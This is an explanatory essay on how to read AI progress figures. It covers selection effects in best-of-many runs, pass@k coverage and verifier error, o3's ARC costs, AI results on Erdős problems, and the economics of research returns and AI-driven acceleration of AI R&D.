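The most direct remedy is revalidation: measuring the chosen result again and discarding the score that led to its selection. If a model that averages 70 was chosen for a lucky 73, a fresh run will still give 70 on average. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent that reruns its few best candidates with new seeds, reports their new averages and counts a candidate as an improvement only if it beats the baseline by at least twice the noise. AutoScientists saves compute by repeating a run only when the gain is small enough to be luck. This check is weaker because a useless change can score well by chance in both runs.

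When the luck comes from the choice of test questions, new seeds aren't enough. The developer also needs held-out questions, which it has never used to choose between candidates. Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions of their loops on 64 such questions. This removed the average exaggeration in the reported gains and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still about as large as a typical gain, so detecting an improvement of a few points takes several hundred held-out questions. If the developer then uses those questions to pick the best of many candidates, the winner's score is again subject to the selection effect.

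Another remedy is to report how many trials went into a score. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed publishing the expected best score for each number of trials. One method might reach 80 on its first trial and 82 after fifty, while another starts at 76 and reaches 84. Which method is better therefore depends on how many trials someone can run. Dodge and colleagues found published comparisons whose conclusions would have changed with more or less compute for tuning.

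Hu and Tang found that requiring strong evidence for every change during the search can reduce the real improvement. On a task of sorting questions by type, a strict statistical test led to 7 to 12 points less real improvement than keeping whatever scored higher, because the test rejected many good changes along with the bad ones. A developer that measures the final result properly can often accept changes on weaker evidence during the search.

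### Real gains from many runs

The exaggeration is sometimes small. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write several programs for the same idea on 31 data-classification tasks. Programs chosen for their good scores beat fresh programs for the same idea by only about 0.4 percentage points, so most of the score came from the idea itself.

Even a heavily exaggerated gain can include a large real one. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a tool that improves a model's instructions by trial and error, using 16 questions to choose between versions of the instructions. On the question-sorting task, the reported gain was 38.8 points, of which 19.2 were real. On a task of sorting bank customers' requests, the reported gain was 18.8 points, of which only 1.2 were real. A reader who saw only the reported gains could not have known how much of each was real.

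Large searches on NanoGPT have also produced improvements that pass strict checks. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes about 10,000 runs by two AI agents in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The runs used 14,000 hours of chip time. Opus 4.7 cut the steps to 2,930, compared with a human baseline of 2,990, and the result passed the contest's statistical test. Most of the gain came from tuning and combining known methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The agents had also accumulated harmful changes, and a thorough round of removing parts and retuning saved about 20 more steps.

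Newer models did much better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 runs with 18 models that had no internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times with random seeds it couldn't change, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck would clear about once in a thousand times. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the best human entry took 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

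Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments, so the number of trials did not explain these differences. The strongest models retested borderline results, removed changes that had stopped helping and returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. Shi and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between the length of an agent's run and its result. In their chip-design tasks, the fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of the experiments but produced only 10% of the real gain.

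Prime Intellect's figures still contain a selection effect, although it affects how good the agents look more than how good their recipes look. The company started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day and continued the most promising one. The winning recipe had passed its own eight-run check, so its speed was very unlikely to be luck, but a typical run by the same model would have done worse. Two runs of one model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, which implies that the best of three would be around 40 steps ahead of the average. At that point Fable 5 had saved 280 steps and Opus 5 had saved 245. Both had clearly beaten the baseline, but the 35-step gap between them was smaller than the typical 54-step gap between two runs of the same model.

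## What repeated attempts at a problem do and do not show

Luck can make the best of many noisy scores look better than it is, but a model that solves a problem on its hundredth attempt has really solved it. That success proves the model can produce a right answer, but people can misread it as proof that the model will produce one when asked.

### One success in many tries

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, whatever happened on the others. All of k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

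1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. The model hasn't improved, and a single attempt still fails 99% of the time.

Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Two models with equal coverage can differ greatly in how reliably they solve problems. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test has a coverage of about 63% in 100 attempts. So does a model that always solves 63% of the problems and never solves the rest. With a single attempt, the first model scores 1% on average and the second scores 63%.

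### The coverage curves

The curves in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made repeated attempts look like a new way to scale AI. Models tried each problem up to 10,000 times. The tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of a sample of competition mathematics problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults in real software, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% in 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% in one. Extra attempts could also save money. Five attempts per fault by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one by GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

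Coverage often rose slowly, in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis. This was puzzling because the formula implies that the chance of failing a given problem shrinks by the same factor with every attempt, which should bring coverage close to 100% much sooner. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the data on 128 mathematics problems and found that each problem did follow the formula. The average rose slowly because some problems had tiny success rates and stayed unsolved long after the others were solved.

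Suppose a model's success rate is 1.9% on half the problems and 0.1% on the other half. The average is still 1%, but coverage in 100 attempts is 47%, compared with 63% if the rate were 1% on every problem. In 1,000 attempts, it is 82% instead of nearly 100%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average success rate into the formula overstates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty.

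Very hard problems also make it risky to extend a coverage curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a distribution of success rates and uses it to predict coverage for more attempts than anyone has made. But *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that the prediction then depends partly on the assumed distribution. If researchers make 100 attempts at each problem, they cannot determine what coverage would be at 1,000 attempts, no matter how many problems they test. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 100 attempts 61% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. When it fails all 100, its results are identical to those of a model that cannot solve the problem at all.

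### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Coverage is useful only if someone can pick out the right attempt, which makes the verifier decisive. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also passes 1% of wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, a model with a 1% success rate produces 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts the 100 right answers and 99 of the wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong. A million attempts would produce a hundred times as many of both and leave the share unchanged. If f is the fraction of wrong answers that the checker passes, the share of accepted answers that are right is

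p / (p + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. The table shows what happens if the developer stops at the first answer that the checker accepts:

| Maximum attempts | Chance that at least one would be right | Developer gets a right answer | Developer gets a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50% | 50% |

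Only a better checker or a better model raises the share of accepted answers that are right. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about half of the accepted answers are right. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, 91% of the accepted answers would be right. If the problem were harder and the model solved it on only 0.1% of attempts, just 9% of the answers accepted by the original checker would be right.

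Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much repeated attempts can help on simple programming tasks when the checker misses some bugs. They used the tasks' standard tests as the checker, then ran a fuller set of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs really worked. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they made.

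In real tasks, unlike in the example, an answer that the checker accepts after many attempts is more likely to be wrong than one it accepts early, because problems that take many attempts tend to be hard. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, because a faulty program lost more points than a working one earned. These models date from 2024, and more thorough tests would raise the best number of attempts for any model.

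Checkers also reject some correct answers. When Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 programming-contest problems on solutions listed as correct, some of those solutions failed on 35 of the problems. On SWE-bench Lite, 11% of the problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another, so a model with many attempts had more chances to pass by luck.

Many tasks have no automatic checker, so the developer must choose an answer in some other way, such as taking the most common one. On mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems a small Llama model solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. The accuracy of the methods they tried for choosing an answer barely improved; the largest gain was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving. Suppose a model gives the right answer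 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include a right answer 97% of the time, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote as the developer collects more attempts, so voting can do worse than a single attempt.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers have also used coverage to study whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or only makes it more likely to give right answers that it could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On one mathematics test, the original version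 of a 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. In an invented example, a model starts with a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. Training raises that chance to 90% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 63%. With 128 attempts per problem, the original model solves nearly all ten, while the trained version solves only seven.

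Mathematics tests usually check only the final answer, so lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems they checked, the original model had reasoned correctly at least once. They concluded that the training they studied makes a model more likely to reach solutions it could already produce, but does not add new ones. Learning from a stronger model's answers, however, could add new solutions.

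Two replies followed within months. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued that coverage gives too much credit for right answers reached through faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept their lead as the number of attempts grew. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model did not solve at any number of attempts tested. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) appears from its title to support the same view.

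The findings are compatible if short training on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while longer training on less familiar kinds can add new ones. None of the experiments covers the leading companies' far larger training runs. If Yue and colleagues' result also held for those runs, it would support the view of OpenAI's chief scientist that later training mostly draws on what pretraining produced. Gains from reinforcement learning would then shrink as the trained model's score on one attempt approached the share of problems the original model solves at least once in many attempts.

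But that limit could be a long way off for tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the chance per step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. The original model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice nobody could have run it enough times to complete the whole task.

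### o3 and the ARC tests

The best-known score that a company got by running many samples came from a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. The test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. Using about 172 times the compute roughly halved the share of wrong answers. On a set of 100 puzzles, o3 solved about 12 more for an extra $453,000, or about $38,000 per additional puzzle solved.

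The dollar figures are rough. The preview never had a public price, and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, so ARC Prize revised its estimates using o3-pro's prices.

Brute force doesn't explain the whole result either. GPT-4o had scored 5%, and o3 made most of its gain over that score with six samples. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the test's public practice puzzles, which may have helped. But ARC Prize thought that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to a score like o3's, and credited new ideas.

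By 2026, a higher score on this family of tests could cost less than a lower one. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that the model scored 62.7% for about $26,000 on the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it saves. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2% and cost nearly $50,000. With a setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. At its highest effort on that setup, it used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, so it was not finding solutions by trying every option.

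These costs are for a whole set of games, so they can't be compared with o3's cost per puzzle. People are still cheaper, at about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. In November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. It also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the puzzles used to test o3.

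### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics provides the strongest counterexample to the idea that a result counts for less if it took many attempts. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A wrong proof has practically no chance of passing, so f in the formula for accepted answers is close to zero. A proof from the thousandth attempt is as valid as one from the first, although the 999 failed attempts cost money.

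Passing a checker still doesn't show that the checker was given the right question. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project that ran an AI on 353 formal statements based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI resolved nine statements from seven problems, but only four of the problems were clearly settled. In other cases, the AI had proved a variant or only some of the parts, or a term could be interpreted in more than one way.

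Early successes on Erdős's problems were modest. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several that, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), were generally regarded as low-hanging fruit. One turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder reported at the time that a new database of AI attempts showed success rates of only 1–2%, with most of the successes on easier problems.

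A trial from early 2026 is unusually informative because the researchers reported how many problems they had tried. They used AI to screen 700 problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, and human experts then assessed the results. The AI produced seemingly new solutions to five problems and found already published solutions to eight others. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading the combined 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because it includes solutions found in the literature. Counting only the five new solutions gives 0.7%, but even that figure is uncertain because nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" on the site means roughly that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and not found one.

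Within months, AI was settling problems that mathematicians cared about a great deal. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he found with Claude Fable 5. In August, OpenAI published new results on ten open problems.

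Adamczewski and Bloom then tested AI under controlled conditions. Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult Erdős conjectures still open in August, and five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. One of these was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős thought that the largest of n such numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra proved that it could.

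The repeated attempts show which successes were reliable. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four attempts, but two others in only one of three attempts. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without resolving any. Those failures didn't show that the problems were beyond AI. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

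In December, the forum user djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* gave the broadest count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been solved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. These problems were neither obscure nor neglected, so the easy problems of January are no longer a good guide to what AI can do in mathematics.

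### Why the number attempted still matters

The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, complained in a 2026 lecture that "Successes are announced and failures are not." A checked proof is still valid, but it is hard to forecast progress from the proofs when failures go unreported. Suppose a company attempts 1,000 open problems in one year and solves 10, then attempts 10,000 equally hard ones the next year and solves 100. Someone who sees only the announcements might infer a tenfold improvement, although the model is no better. If the company had instead solved 100 out of 1,000 in the second year, its success rate would have risen tenfold, which would be an important change.

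Leaving out failures also makes a solution look cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find its ten solutions in August would cost about $2,000, or $200 each. According to a commenter on Understanding AI, OpenAI had also tried problems that it failed to solve. The commenter guessed that the company had succeeded on 1–5% of its targets. Adamczewski and Bloom counted their failures. Their official test cost about $20,000 for two solutions, or $10,000 each. Across all their attempts, the five solutions took more than $220,000 of compute, or at least $44,000 each. The problems differed in difficulty, so the gap isn't all due to unreported failures, but a forecaster who budgeted $200 for the next open problem would probably be budgeting too little.

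METR (2026) proposed the rate at which people solve problems on long-standing lists as a crude measure of mathematical progress, and djbinder's count is similar. Because the lists are fixed in advance, an AI company can't inflate the results by choosing easy targets. But neither measure includes the number of attempts, so a rise could come from better models or from more attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom's test is a better comparison because it gave every model the same problems and the same budget. Two successes against none would be weak evidence on its own, since a model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would still solve none of 68 about one time in eight. But the two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved in the official test were the ones it resolved on every attempt, while all four other models failed on both. The number of attempts can't explain that difference, so at least some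 of the progress came from a better model.

The success rate on one batch of problems is a poor predictor of the success rate on the next. The easiest problems get solved first, so a second pass by the same model will usually solve fewer, while a better model may solve many that its predecessor failed. Forecasting whether a particular famous problem will be solved requires estimating how much the models will improve and how many attempts someone will pay for. A model's success rate on a single attempt is a better guide to how it will do on a mathematician's next question than any list of solved problems.

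## Whether more research effort brings faster progress

Anyone forecasting how much models will improve has to estimate how much progress AI companies get from their research effort. A company that doubles its research staff might double its rate of progress, or it might need the extra people just to maintain the old rate because the easiest ideas have already been found. Economists have a standard model of this problem and have fitted it to industries with much longer histories than AI.

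### The research-returns model

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed to reach a given capability halves. Ȧ is the amount by which A rises in a year, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice the labour brings twice the improvement, and if λ is lower, researchers partly get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

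Ȧ / A = L^λ / A^β

If β is zero, a team of constant size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the percentage falls as efficiency rises.

When progress is steady, the ratio λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Economists often call this ratio r, the returns to research. If λ and β are both 1, then r is 1, and a team of constant size adds the same amount of efficiency each year. Efficiency goes from 1 to 2, then 3, then 4, so its growth rate falls from 100% to 50% and then 33%. To keep doubling efficiency every year, a company has to double its team every year. A company that announces twice as many researchers may therefore only be maintaining its previous rate of progress.

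The ratio r matters even more if AI does the research. Suppose the research labour that AI supplies grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Each improvement then adds labour but also makes the next improvement harder to find. If r is above 1, the added labour outweighs the added difficulty and progress keeps speeding up. If r is below 1, progress slows down unless something else, such as compute, keeps growing.

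### Chips and software

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results across several industries, measuring effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. In their best-known example, the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much percentage growth.

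Chip research still yielded large gains. Over four decades, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which puts r at roughly 5. Ideas got much harder to find, but chips kept improving because the industry kept increasing its effort.

The same ratio, r, is much less certain for AI software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites studies of software and AI algorithms in which better algorithms alone did not make further progress accelerate. In a 2025 forecast of AI-driven software progress, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both progress that gradually slows and progress that speeds itself up.

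Researchers know more about the efficiency gains than about the effort behind them. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. If research effort doubled once a year over that period, efficiency doubled about 1.35 times for each doubling of effort (r was about 1.35). If effort doubled every six months, r was half as large.

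### The NanoGPT record history

The public NanoGPT speedrun, on which METR tested its research agents, is a small case with precisely measured gains. A METR note classifies the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, making training 31 times as fast, with an average speed gain of about 4.6% per record.

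The gain per record fell steeply over time, which the average doesn't show. In the contest's public log, the twentieth record, from January 2025, is about 3 minutes. The first 20 records therefore made training about 15 times as fast, or about 14% faster per record. The next 57 roughly doubled the speed again, or about 1.3% per record. Contestants halved the training time almost four times in the first eight months and only about once in the following fourteen.

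The source of the ideas also changed. Most early records used ideas from published research. One contestant made training 30% faster essentially by switching to a newly released software library. Only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented for the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. Yet over the whole history, invented ideas made training only 1.6 times as fast, while adapted ideas made it 3.0 times as fast and imported ideas 6.7 times. But developers later used one of the inventions, an optimizer called Muon, to train large models such as Kimi K2.

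Smaller gains per record don't prove that each percentage point takes more work, because contestants may have started submitting smaller steps. The log includes neither hours worked nor failed attempts. The two contributors who told METR that a 1% gain took about 15 hours were recalling only six records, too few to show a trend. Still, contestants who could once gain 30% by borrowing an idea now often have to invent something to gain 1% or 2%, so each percentage point very probably does take more work than before.

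Returns also diminish faster in the contest than in AI research as a whole, because contestants must keep working on one small model and one target. An AI company can move its researchers to a newer problem with easier gains, as OpenAI did when it turned from larger pretraining runs to reasoning models.

### When AI tools increase activity

Measuring research effort is even harder now that researchers work with AI, because AI can increase how much people do by much more than how much they achieve. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

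That slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects programmers' speed. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals ran from a substantial speedup to a 9% slowdown, so neither result rules out zero effect.

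The real speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

A trial can miss time that AI saves if developers keep some tasks out of it. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to two hours each and doesn't change the other seven, so it saves 24 of the 100 hours. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

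METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. The first trial still gives reason to distrust self-reports, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

Work that AI speeds up can also be less valuable. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because people with AI often take on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. If a researcher builds a chart viewer in ten minutes instead of five hours, the work goes 30 times as fast. But if the researcher would never have spent five hours on it, the viewer may be worth only a few minutes of ordinary work.

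### From lines of code to research progress

Anthropic's figures show how much the apparent gain can depend on the measure used. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

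In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported a much lower outside estimate that spring. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, put the gain in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold. Todd calculated that this would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute.

| What someone measured or estimated in spring 2026 | Increase |
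|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8-fold |
| Output, by staff members' own estimates | 4-fold |
| Labour productivity, by Greenblatt's estimate | 1.6-fold |
| Overall pace of AI progress, by Todd's calculation | 1.2-fold |

A simple calculation shows why progress should rise by less than code even if all the code is good. Suppose that coding and other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, matter equally to research, and that AI speeds up only the coding. Under a common economic formula, eight times the code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. In a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to

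(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With no extra compute, 2.8 times the labour makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. If half of the new code were useless, the same calculation would give progress about 1.5 times as fast.

Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that the eightfold rise in code implies that AI coding tools have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. That depends on the new code being roughly as useful as the old. Another METR study gives reason for caution, because it found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

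### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Todd's 1.2-fold figure was soon out of date. The best evidence that research has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

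Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

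METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. This fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was then getting the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had gotten earlier. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

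Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. But METR saw the evidence before the company removed it, took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions. The result also surprised well-informed people. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

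Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Suppose research labour and research compute both grow fourfold. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress would be four times as fast, but the extra labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. After accounting for research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this dispute, since most research compute goes to experiments instead of final training runs.

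### Choosing better experiments

A company can also learn more from the same number of experiments by choosing them better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models do this. On each of eight research tasks, the model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments, so the tested model's programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

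A model's multiplier was the compute an expert needed to reach a score divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same score. If an expert took 40 hours of chip time and the model took 20, the multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

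The models' final scores, measured relative to the experts, improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no clear sign of acceleration. Diminishing returns can explain part of the difference. If every doubling of compute adds 5 points to a score, a researcher who needs half as much compute as an expert finishes only 5 points ahead, and one who needs a quarter finishes 10 points ahead. A rapidly growing compute multiplier can therefore produce modest gains in the final score.

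The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the test doesn't show that people would have been more inventive. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured the random variation between runs and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

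TasteVal's tasks have quick, clear scores, unlike many problems at AI companies. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although a drop of that size on so few tasks could be due to chance. The models also never had to decide which problems were worth solving. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI can get more from each experiment on a well-defined problem, but weaker evidence about research as a whole.

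### Whether AI labour can outrun harder ideas

The futurist and author Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he doubts that the process can sustain itself. He argues that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now for progress to sustain itself. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

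*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose model Naam uses, puts the shortfall much lower. By its rough calculation, each point on the Epoch index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more labour or compute from outside. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9%. The calculation relies on engineers' reported gains, which are weak evidence, but the gain per point seems to have been growing.

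Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI labour is already offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She reasons backwards from METR's result. If capabilities are improving twice as fast and training compute is not responsible, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Algorithms depend on experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses the gain is now about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, but METR's first trial is a reason not to rely on that agreement.

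Cotra's argument also shows that sustaining faster progress requires AI to keep raising researchers' productivity. In the earlier example, r is 1 and a company doubles both its staff and its algorithmic efficiency every year. To double the growth rate, AI must first make each researcher twice as productive. Efficiency then quadruples every year while the staff only doubles, so the productivity gain has to reach fourfold after one year and eightfold after two. If it stayed at twofold, progress would gradually fall back towards its old rate.

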